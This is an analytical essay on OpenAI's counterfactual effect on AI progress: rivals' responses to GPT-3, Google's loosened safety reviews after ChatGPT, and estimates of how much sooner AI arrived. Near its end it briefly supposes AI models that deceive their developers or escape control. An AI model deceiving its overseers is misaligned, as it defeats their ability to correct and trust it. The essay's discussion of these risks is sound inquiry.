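The upper half of the table shows that language models were already growing quickly before GPT-3. After GPT-2, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each set a new record for size before OpenAI regained it. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a "gold rush" towards ever larger language models, and dates it from the success of Google's BERT in 2018. GPT-3 was a much bigger increase in size than any of the earlier models, but several companies were already building larger models.

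The dates in the lower half also make rivals look slower than they were. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) dates Gopher to December 2020, a year before DeepMind announced it. DeepMind therefore had a model larger than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI published, although Manheim writes in *How OpenAI* that OpenAI was effectively alone in large language models through 2021.

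### Did OpenAI redirect the field?

The case that GPT-3 drew rivals into large language models is strongest for DeepMind, whose leader, Hassabis, had a theory about why such models would fail. DeepMind's original business plan had called it a mistake to think "that language is intelligence expressed". Hassabis explained his reasons to Mallaby in a chapter of UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine*. He thought a system could read all of Wikipedia and still not understand what a glass weighs, because it had never picked one up. He also assumed human life was so varied that all the text on the internet would cover only a tiny part of it.

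Hassabis now says he misjudged both points. Language contained more information about the physical world than he expected, and a few trillion tokens were enough to capture most of human experience. He calls the models "unreasonably effective". Somebody had to build a large model and try it to find this out, because a formula for the loss couldn't show whether a model that predicted words very well had also learned what they refer to. Hassabis was speaking after ChatGPT's release, though, and in this passage he doesn't say which model changed his mind.

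Huxiu's Chinese essay *DeepMind往事* ("DeepMind's past", 2026) gives a more precise account, drawn from Mallaby's biography. In autumn 2019 a researcher moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. He wanted to warn Hassabis to take language models seriously but couldn't reveal that OpenAI was working on a much larger one, so he passed on an essay he had already published, which argued that language was enough. In 2020 DeepMind began a language project with a target of 64 billion parameters. Then GPT-3 came out with 175 billion, and DeepMind raised its target to 280 billion, the size of its Gopher model.

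The essay is a second-hand account, so its details need caution. If they are right, they partly support both views. Before it saw GPT-3, DeepMind had already decided to build a language model almost four times the size of the largest then known. GPT-3 then led it to more than quadruple the planned size. OpenAI may also have influenced the earlier decision, through the new recruit's hints.

GPT-3 seems to have changed what DeepMind's researchers worked on well before its leaders felt they were in a commercial fight. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that DeepMind was not alarmed about OpenAI until ChatGPT. That seems to be evidence against GPT-3's influence, but a lab can take up a rival's idea without feeling threatened by the rival. DeepMind kept Gopher for research and had no plans to release it.

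### Was Google about to do it anyway?

Google Brain, which was still separate from DeepMind, had worked on language for much longer. Its researchers had produced the transformer, BERT, T5 and the chatbot Meena by January 2020, and it had more computing power than OpenAI. In June 2020, a month after GPT-3, Google published GShard, a translation system with 600 billion parameters that it must have started before GPT-3 came out. In 2021 it published the Switch Transformer, which had more than a trillion parameters.

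Both were "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each token and so need far less computing than their parameter counts suggest. Translation is also a narrower task than responding to whatever a user might type into GPT-3. But Google clearly had the engineers, the chips and the desire to build very large networks, and it didn't need to learn from OpenAI that size helped.

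Google may have lacked a reason to put a general-purpose language model ahead of its other projects. In *Book Review*, millicosm argues that Google and DeepMind both produced language models but never made them central to their strategy, as OpenAI did. The gap between Meena and GPT-3 fits this account. Meena was already a promising chatbot in January 2020, and Google could have afforded a model far larger than Meena's 2.6 billion parameters. It announced LaMDA, which was about 50 times larger, some 16 months later.

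Large projects take time, so Google might have planned the larger chatbot all along despite that delay. But the delay is also what one would expect if GPT-3 had persuaded Google's managers to pay for the chatbot.

### The mistake that rivals copied

The models themselves show one clear trace of OpenAI's influence. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that OpenAI's 2020 advice on using extra computing power was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase both equally, by about 3.2 times each.

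The error came partly from the way OpenAI ran its experiments. During training, developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to a model's parameters, and the model does best if this reduction ends when the training text does. OpenAI used one long schedule for all its models and took some of its measurements partway through, when the adjustments were still large. This made short training runs look less effective than they were and distorted the estimate of how much text a model needs. Most of OpenAI's test models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

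Hoffmann and colleagues tested their correction by building Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, more than four times as many. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing on a wide range of tests, and because it was smaller it also took less computing to run. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the computing that went into GPT-3 would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

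So GPT-3's training was wasteful, yet other developers imitated it closely. Jurassic-1 and Gopher were both trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, and Megatron-Turing on 270 billion, even though these models ranged from 178 to 530 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the common figure to OpenAI's scaling paper and GPT-3's training setup. Developers working independently would probably have chosen more varied amounts of text.

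This is good evidence that GPT-3 shaped how rivals built their models, but weaker evidence about whether they would have built them without GPT-3, since a company that had already decided to train a huge model would naturally borrow settings that were known to work. It also shows that a demonstration can influence others even when the training method behind it is poor. GPT-3 worked well enough to convince people, and DeepMind then improved the method and published the result, so DeepMind is responsible for some of the progress that followed GPT-3.

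### What would settle the question

Internal budgets would be the most useful evidence of GPT-3's influence on rivals. If Google's spending on language models was flat until May 2020 and then jumped, GPT-3 probably caused the jump. If spending was already rising steeply, GPT-3 mattered less. Project start dates would be nearly as useful, because a 2019 plan for a general-purpose model of 100 billion parameters or more would be strong evidence that Google was about to build one on its own. Statements by the people involved are more reliable if they date from 2020, because anyone looking back after ChatGPT knows which ideas succeeded. Google's budgets and emails from this period are not public.

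The available evidence suggests that GPT-3 influenced some rivals more than others. It seems to have been decisive for EleutherAI and for Meta's OPT, and important for Huawei and Naver. It led DeepMind to make its existing project much larger. It probably affected how urgently Google wanted such a model more than Google Brain's ability to build one. Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, did not need to be persuaded to pursue large language models.

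However, even the companies that most clearly followed OpenAI might have built large language models without it. Google was still publishing most of its research in 2020. If Google had built the first very large general-purpose model, Huawei, Naver and Meta would have learned much the same thing from its paper as they did from OpenAI's, but later.

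## Did ChatGPT make other labs less careful?

GPT-3 gave other labs a reason to build large language models, but Google and Anthropic kept their best chatbots from the general public. Both changed their minds within months of ChatGPT's release. Critics of OpenAI say its competitors became less careful as well as faster.

### How OpenAI came to release ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told staff to release a free public chatbot in two weeks. The order confused some of them, because they had spent the year on GPT-4, which was nearly ready and due out in early 2023. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times, reports that the plan changed because some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first and thought that releasing an older model would bring in feedback for improving the new one. Staff updated an unreleased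 chatbot that used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had finished training in early 2022, and released it as ChatGPT on 30 November.

According to millicosm's summary of Mallaby's history of DeepMind, OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. The Times article doesn't name the rivals the executives had in mind, but its sources described the same fear of a competing release only about two months after the launch, so competition probably did determine the timing.

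Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped that year. The most optimistic guess among OpenAI's employees was 100,000 users, and ChatGPT had 100 million within two months, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI turned an accident into a $86 billion startup*. The Times's sources put the figure at just over 30 million, still one of the fastest rises of any software product.

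The rumour about Anthropic was false, but Anthropic did have a chatbot. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* that the company had finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, and that Amodei, its chief executive, decided not to release it. Amodei said in 2026 that he had worried it "would kick off an arms race", according to NDTV. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said the delay lasted roughly six months and added that Anthropic had been unsure how safe the model was. This account makes Anthropic look good, but the company gave a similar explanation at the time. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, it said it had begun to deploy Claude once the best publicly available models were closer to matching it.

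Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back did not prevent a race and may have helped start one, because OpenAI's executives evidently knew enough about Claude to fear it but did not know that Anthropic was delaying its release. A public promise to wait might have reassured them, but it would also have revealed to everyone that such a chatbot existed.

Google had LaMDA but had shown it to only a small number of people. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, calls it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*, and says he and his colleagues were frustrated that they couldn't launch it. In December 2022 Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff that Google's models were as capable as OpenAI's, but that the company had to be more cautious than a start-up because the technology could damage its reputation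 (TechYes, 2022). Executives also worried about how chatbots would affect search advertising, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

Google's caution was therefore partly commercial, so it could easily weaken when the market changed. Once millions of people were happily using a chatbot that made mistakes, Google risked less embarrassment by releasing one. It also had more to lose by waiting. Search was a $149 billion business, so a delay that lost Google even 1% of it would have cost about $1.5 billion.

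### Google's code red

Pichai took nine days to change Google's agenda and order a set of AI products, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). A team under Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had spent weeks preparing slides for an executive meeting on product safety. One Friday afternoon, Walker told them to prepare new ones. He now needed to persuade the executives on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council to give up their "customary caution".

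The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Pichai declared a "code red" that December and brought back Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to review its AI strategy. Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin* reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023.

Fast Company Middle East noted that Google hurried to announce its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a Bing chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. On 20 April it announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge into Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. In the announcement, quoted in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, Pichai promised "more capable systems more safely and responsibly".

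About five months after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, DeepMind had for years been under no pressure to add to Google's profits, but Google now relied on it to transform its main products. Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT.

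In April 2026 Hassabis told the interviewer Cleo Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, that the labs were in a "ferocious commercial pressure race", made worse by the rivalry between the United States and China. He would have preferred the last stages of building AGI to resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory where scientists from many countries work together, even if that took a decade or two longer. He also gave OpenAI credit, saying that the leading labs had "fairly equivalent systems" in 2022 but that their researchers were so aware of the flaws that they didn't realise people would find the systems useful. If so, what Google learned from ChatGPT was mostly how many people wanted a chatbot, since it already knew how to build one.

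### Faster releases and weaker precautions

A company becomes less careful only when it checks a product less thoroughly or releases something it would previously have considered too risky. It can release products faster without taking more risk, by moving people from other projects or cutting bureaucracy. Some of Google's changes were of this kind. Before the code red, its engineers had trouble getting access to the company's most advanced models, and Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on its chatbots until 2020, told Bloomberg he saw "some positive changes".

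Google became less careful. A presentation obtained by The New York Times and quoted in the forum post *NYT* set out plans to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept. It described a "Green Lane" to speed up ethics reviews and proposed that teams developing AI conduct some reviews themselves. Google would prioritize accuracy and safety for the search chatbot, but set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to reduce hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them.

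*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried in Insurance Journal, reports that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her reviewers in December 2022 that compromises might be necessary. Google scored its products on their readiness for release. On fairness, its term for reducing bias, a product might now need only "80, 85 percent, or something" rather than 99%, while the requirement for child safety stayed at 100%.

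Testers then found that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In March, members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. She replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

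Bloomberg relied on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, some of whom had clearly fallen out with Google. Others at the company thought Bard had been through enough checks and was safer than its competitors. Google's ethics work was already in trouble before ChatGPT. The company had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021, and two employees said most product reviews were voluntary. But that decline doesn't explain why Google revised its standards within weeks of ChatGPT's launch and tied the revision to the pace of releases, so ChatGPT very probably caused the revision.

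The evidence about other companies is thinner:

- **Meta:** Employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. This shows that staff felt pressure, but not that Meta lowered its standards.
- **Microsoft:** Ethicists and other employees warned about the technology behind a planned chatbot ten months before Bard's launch, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. That was about half a year before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused the plan. Microsoft and Amazon had cut their AI ethics teams by March 2023, as Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, reported, but technology companies were laying off staff of all kinds.
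- **OpenAI:** The clearest report of shortened testing is about OpenAI itself. In 2024 its testers squeezed the safety evaluations of a new model, GPT-4o, into one week despite complaints from employees, according to the Sun Journal.
- **Anthropic:** In February 2026 the company gave up its commitment to pause development of a model that its own reviews classified as dangerous. It cited competitive pressure and stalled federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). By then it had many competitors, and nobody can say how much of the pressure went back to ChatGPT.

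However, a company in a fierce race can evidently still hold a model back. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, and gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first.

Hassabis has described competition as both a good and a bad influence on AI labs. In January 2026 he said commercial pressures were "actually driving the right type of behavior" and pointed to business customers, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). By June he was worrying about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Both views may be right. A bank will pay more for a model that keeps its data private, so labs have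 a commercial reason to provide that sort of safety. They have much less commercial reason to find out whether a future model might deceive its developers.

The standards Google lowered for Bard concerned bias, falsehoods and bad advice. Bard was too weak to escape anyone's control, so releasing it early added almost nothing directly to the risk of catastrophe. But when a competitor appeared, Google overrode people whose job was to say no, and the worry is that the same could happen with a more dangerous model. Google's fixed threshold for child safety suggests that some standards are harder to lower than others.

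### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI defends its releases as part of a policy of iterative deployment. Altman, who ranks the policy among OpenAI's best decisions, wrote in his "Ten years" essay that releasing early versions lets people form intuitions, so that "society and the technology can co-evolve". He acknowledged that the policy was controversial at first.

The argument for releasing weak AI early has two parts. First, schools, courts and governments adapt slowly, so they need experience with weak AI before they face strong AI. A lab that worked in secret until it had AGI would give them none. Second, millions of users will find problems that a lab's own testers miss, and it is better to find them while the model is too weak to do much damage.

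Hassabis now accepts both parts of the argument. He told Abram that it is probably better for people to try AI in incremental steps than for AGI to arrive one day as a shock, and that developers can't fully understand their systems until millions of people have tested them. His agreement is some evidence for the argument because he had wanted a different path, though he runs a business that now releases its models this way.

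ChatGPT only partly fits the policy of gradual release. Executives did want feedback when they ordered the release, so Altman didn't invent that motive afterwards, and GPT-3.5 was a modest technical step. But gradual release didn't require giving only two weeks' notice or acting on a rumour about a competitor. The number of users also grew enormously, and Capital Brief describes an attempt to "drip feed" awareness of AI that became a tsunami.

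A more serious problem is that releasing models can speed up the progress society is supposed to adapt to. Suppose labs working in private would take ten years to develop five generations of models, the last of which is AGI, and the public would then encounter it without warning. Releasing each generation replaces that one large shock with five smaller ones, two years apart. If the releases attract so much investment that all five arrive within five years, people have only one year to adapt to each. That may still be better than a single shock, but it helps less than releases two years apart would, and AGI arrives five years sooner.

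### Did early alarm make up for the race?

Andrew Critch defended OpenAI on the grounds that ChatGPT made people take AI risk seriously while AI was still fairly weak. The timing supports him, since better models had not been enough to alarm people who never used them. In an interview copied in *Prompt to Claude for summarizing trancated transcript of Ezra Klien interview*, Amodei recalled that there was "surprisingly little public attention to the models" in 2021 and 2022, even though they kept improving.

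On 30 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists. That November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

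The summit is better evidence than the signatures. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had worried about extinction for years, so their signatures show mainly that they now had an audience. But governments had never met at that level to discuss the subject. The summit also got companies to put their precautions in writing. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)* (2023) summarises one of these documents, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and a council to oversee the work.

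If ChatGPT did some good by raising the alarm about AI, that benefit still counts, but it was largely an accident, since OpenAI didn't release it for that purpose. According to the Times's sources, Altman was afraid that too much hype would provoke a regulatory backlash, and he asked Brockman to delete a tweet saying that ChatGPT had reached two million users.

Critics reply that without ChatGPT there would still have been alarm, but no race. They are plausibly right about the alarm, because Google and Anthropic already had comparable chatbots and somebody would eventually have released one. But a chatbot popular enough to alarm governments would also have shown every competitor how much demand there was, which makes it harder to believe that there would have been no race. Google's executives and the public were both reacting to a capable chatbot that reached tens of millions of people in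 a few weeks. If Google had instead added LaMDA to its search engine gradually, both the race and the alarm might have been smaller.

The critics' argument is stronger if they imagine a world without OpenAI, rather than one without only ChatGPT. Microsoft would have had no OpenAI model to use against Google's search business, and Anthropic's founders could not have left OpenAI to start their own company. A chatbot from Google might then have alarmed the public without facing such well-funded competitors. The race could have been milder, though Meta and others could still have entered it.

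The alarm has also achieved less than its defenders hoped. The Bletchley declaration was not binding. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, partly because of the lack of federal regulation. After more than three years of public concern, the United States still had no rules that would let a careful company slow down without falling behind.

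## How much sooner did AI advance because of OpenAI?

Published guesses of how much sooner AI advanced because of OpenAI range from one week to seven years, and one prominent researcher thinks OpenAI delayed AGI. If another company would have built the same systems a few weeks later, OpenAI barely changed how long the world has to prepare for advanced AI, but if that would have taken five more years, the speedup may be OpenAI's largest effect on AI risk.

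These are all estimates of how much later someone would first have achieved a given capability, such as GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples, if OpenAI had never existed. We can't work that out from when OpenAI's rivals reached it, because they could see what OpenAI was doing. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but that gap shows only how fast a lab can follow another.

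The delay also depends on which capability we consider. If the first popular chatbot had come two years later, AGI might be delayed by only one year, because developers who start late can sometimes catch up.

### The published guesses

One of the longest estimates is in the comments on Andrew Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*. The reader who thought AI progress depended mainly on discoveries guessed that, without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have appeared three to seven years later. OpenAI had made two unusual bets, on scaling GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and on RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. The reader argued that few organisations could have made those bets and fewer would have wanted to. The reader also asked whether anyone thought OpenAI's benefits could "outweigh an extra 3 to 7 years of working on alignment", but called the figure "just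 my eyeballing" and wanted better estimates.

Someone else in that discussion thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing similar products. This conflicts less than it seems to with the guess of three to seven years, because that guess is about a world without GPT-3 as well as ChatGPT, in which Google's models might also have been smaller or later. The six-month guess only leaves out ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when Google already had LaMDA and PaLM. Even so, a seven-year delay would mean nothing like ChatGPT until late 2029, which is hard to believe given that Google had built Meena, a promising chatbot, by January 2020.

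Ben Cottier made the most careful estimate for the think tank Rethink Priorities. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), he first asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, going by what they knew just before it came out. He combined three answers:

- The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication. Cottier gave this 30% of the weight.
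- Many models use about ten times as much computing as the trend predicts. Allowing for that, GPT-3 was only two months early. This got 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large models at a safety-focused lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in the same direction about a year sooner. This got 20%.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier's 90% range was 5 to 17 months.

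A model that arrives 11 months early may speed up other developers by less than 11 months. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, who left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

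This figure probably understates OpenAI's influence, because it is based on a scenario without GPT-3 but with everything that came before it. Cottier notes that Nvidia based its Megatron model heavily on GPT-2, and that Meta, AI21 Labs and others later used Megatron's code to train their own large models. Without OpenAI, there would have been no GPT-2. But Sutskever and his colleagues would still have been working somewhere, quite possibly at Google, where they might have argued for the same bet.

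The shortest estimate covers only ChatGPT. In early 2023, readers of Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued over how much extra investment ChatGPT had attracted. One suggested $10 billion, in a year when total investment in AI might be $200 billion to $500 billion. A researcher who had worked on RLHF replied that an increase of 2% to 5% would bring AGI forward by a week or two at most. Counting other effects, the researcher thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The reader who had suggested $10 billion objected that this money would be aimed at AGI more directly than most AI spending, and might count for three to five times as much.

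The estimate of one to four weeks now looks too low. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of computing, shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. At the slower rate, sales would have ended 2023 at less than half their actual level and taken about 11 more months to reach it. ChatGPT wasn't the only cause, since Nvidia also had a much better chip to sell, and getting hardware 11 months sooner doesn't bring AGI 11 months closer. But if ChatGPT caused even a quarter of the surge, it moved the supply of hardware forward by nearly three months.

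### Worlds with more than OpenAI missing

David Manheim's "The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline" (2025) is fiction, and he warns readers that it isn't evidence. In his story, nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies develop language models as dull office software. They first use as much computing as GPT-3.5 needed in 2025, about three years later than in reality. By the time they notice how well larger models work, hardware is far cheaper. By 2028 they have mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, but hardly anyone has spent those years thinking about safety.

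A reader of Manheim's story thought a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have been only six months to a year behind ours by 2025. Films, the Turing test and Moore's law had interested engineers in thinking machines long before either man wrote about them. Manheim replied that people wrongly treat technology as predetermined. He pointed out that solar power languished for a couple of decades without excitement or market pressure.

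Neither guess is about OpenAI alone. Manheim imagines a world that also lacks DeepMind, Anthropic and the whole movement of people worried about AI, while his reader imagines one without the movement's best-known thinkers. If only OpenAI were missing, Hassabis would still be trying to build AGI, and rich people who feared Google would still have a reason to fund a competitor, so the delay should be shorter than if all of them were missing.

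François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed it for ending the open publication of leading research and for starting a craze for language models that had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He called such models an off-ramp on the path to AGI.

His complaint about secrecy may have some merit, although rivals have quickly matched each other's models without published details. His larger claim holds only if language models are a dead end, which looks much less likely than it did in 2024. In August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

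The guesses remove different things from history and measure the delay to different events, which explains much of the spread:

| Source | What is removed | What comes later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | A system like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years |
| Another reader of the same post | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Similar products from Google and others | About 6 months |
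| Cottier | Knowledge of GPT-3 | DeepMind's and Google's large language models | 6 months (1 to 18) |
| Reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Manheim's story | OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI-risk movement | Models on the scale of GPT-3.5 | About 3 years |
| Manheim's reader | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | AI progress as of 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
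| Chollet on the Dwarkesh Podcast | OpenAI | AGI | 5 to 10 years *sooner* |

### Would somebody else have done it?

Researchers often reach the same idea independently. Several people worked out backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, during the 1970s and 1980s, and Baidu noticed the regular gains from scale before OpenAI did. But many years can pass before anyone spends serious money on a good idea.

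Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's project, concludes that independent discovery played little part in the spread of models like GPT-3. If OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have taken about six more months to discover either the scaling laws or a model as capable as GPT-3, again with a range of one to 18 months. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they hadn't grasped how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve.

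Some people expected Google Brain and DeepMind to keep overlooking scaling. A reader of the July 2020 LessWrong post *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked why Google hadn't already trained a model like GPT-3. The writer Gwern answered that Google Brain was too practical to gamble on scale, and that DeepMind expected to reproduce the brain piece by piece, which might take another decade or two. He wrote that both had the money but not "the courage of their convictions". If he was right, it is plausible that such a model would have arrived several years later without OpenAI. However, Irving's account suggests that part of DeepMind was already moving towards scaling, and a later comment on the post says that both labs had moved enormously in that direction after May 2020. That was after they had seen GPT-3, so it is unclear how long the shift would have taken without it.

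Rivals now catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the organization's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model has led for as long since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024. By the summer of 2026 the lead had changed another 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

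If OpenAI had shut down at the start of 2026, other companies would probably have matched its next model within months. They might not have done as well if OpenAI had never existed, because copying a success is easier than being the first to pay for the attempt, and the company that overtook GPT-4 was founded by people who had learned to build such models at OpenAI.

### Compute overhang

Even if rivals had started much later, they might have made up some of the lost time by using the compute overhang, the spare computing power that would have built up in the meantime.

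*Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that the world already had such an overhang in 2020. It estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $40 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so any of them could have paid for a model 100 times larger. The post said they might do so within months.

A worked example shows how an overhang shortens a delay. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes log 1000 ÷ log 5, or 4.3 years. If developers start two years late, a figure invented for illustration, and then increase their computing at the same rate, they finish two years late.

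Now suppose the spare hardware lets them increase computing sixfold each year, the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for the actual growth rate. The thousandfold increase would then take 3.9 years instead of 4.3, so they would finish only 1.6 years late. They would also start with better chips. Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so after a two-year delay their first model would use 2.2 times as much computing for the same budget, leaving only a 450-fold increase.

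| After a two-year late start | Time from first model to the thousandfold level | Final delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 4.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 6 times a year | 3.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 times a year, with better chips at the start | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 4 times a year | 5.0 years | 2.7 years |

The last row accounts for the possibility that a late start could also have slowed growth. Without GPT-3 and ChatGPT to impress investors, companies might have ordered fewer chips, and manufacturers would have had less reason to improve them. If growth were four times a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a two-year delay would become 2.7 years.

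There is some evidence for catching up. Rethink Priorities estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million, and that Meta trained its equivalent, OPT, two years later for $1.7 million. But part of that saving came from published methods and free software, much of which existed because large language models had become popular. Companies also used their spare capacity more slowly than the 2020 post predicted. If training compute grows fivefold a year, reaching 100 times GPT-3's level takes nearly three years rather than months.

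Without OpenAI, it seems most likely that something like ChatGPT would have arrived one to three years later. Cottier's six months is a sensible starting point for GPT-3, but the delay would have been longer without GPT-2, and Google's reluctance to release a chatbot would have added more. The delay to today's best models would probably be somewhat shorter, perhaps six months to two years, because the late starters would have had better hardware. These ranges are judgments, and someone who shares Gwern's view of Google and DeepMind in 2020 could reasonably choose higher numbers.

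### Is an earlier arrival worse?

Critics complain that OpenAI's chatbots "burn timeline", a phrase Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence in about 2043, which gave safety researchers about twenty years to learn to control it. A chatbot that brings that date closer leaves them less time, even if it never hurts anyone itself.

If AGI comes a year sooner, safety researchers lose the last year before its arrival, which may be especially valuable because they would have had the most colleagues and the best tools then. For example, if safety research grew by 30% a year for twenty years, the final year would account for about 23% of all the work. The loss is smaller if the field grows mainly because AI is advancing, since faster progress would then also attract researchers sooner.

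Bostrom pointed out that delay also harms people alive today. A little under 1% of them die each year, and safe AGI might prevent many of those deaths. Someone who cares only about them might therefore accept AGI a year earlier if losing that year raised the risk of extinction by much less than one percentage point.

People more often defend an early start by arguing that it makes progress slower and more visible. In the example above, developers who start late with better chips go from the first large model to one with a thousand times the computing in 3.4 years instead of 4.3, so governments and researchers have almost eleven months less to react. Some of OpenAI's early staff made this argument. Manheim's story dramatises it: companies respond to each accident by buying monitoring software while their models become superhuman.

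But starting early only helps in this way if it uses up spare computing power without creating more. OpenAI's products did create more, because chip sales surged after ChatGPT and gave every developer more hardware to train the next models. The world may therefore have got both an earlier start and fast progress.

A reader of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* thought safety research before language models might have been mostly wasted, because many researchers had assumed that an advanced AI would follow its instructions too literally, with disastrous results. In one old thought experiment, a machine can bring about any outcome you describe. You ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building. The reader thought a machine guided by a language model would probably understand the request.

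That overstates the case, because understanding what people want is different from wanting to do it, and an AI that understands us well could also be good at deceiving us. Still, researchers plainly learn things from real models that they couldn't have learned from thought experiments. How much this helps OpenAI's case depends on whether OpenAI sped up AGI by as much as it sped up the models.

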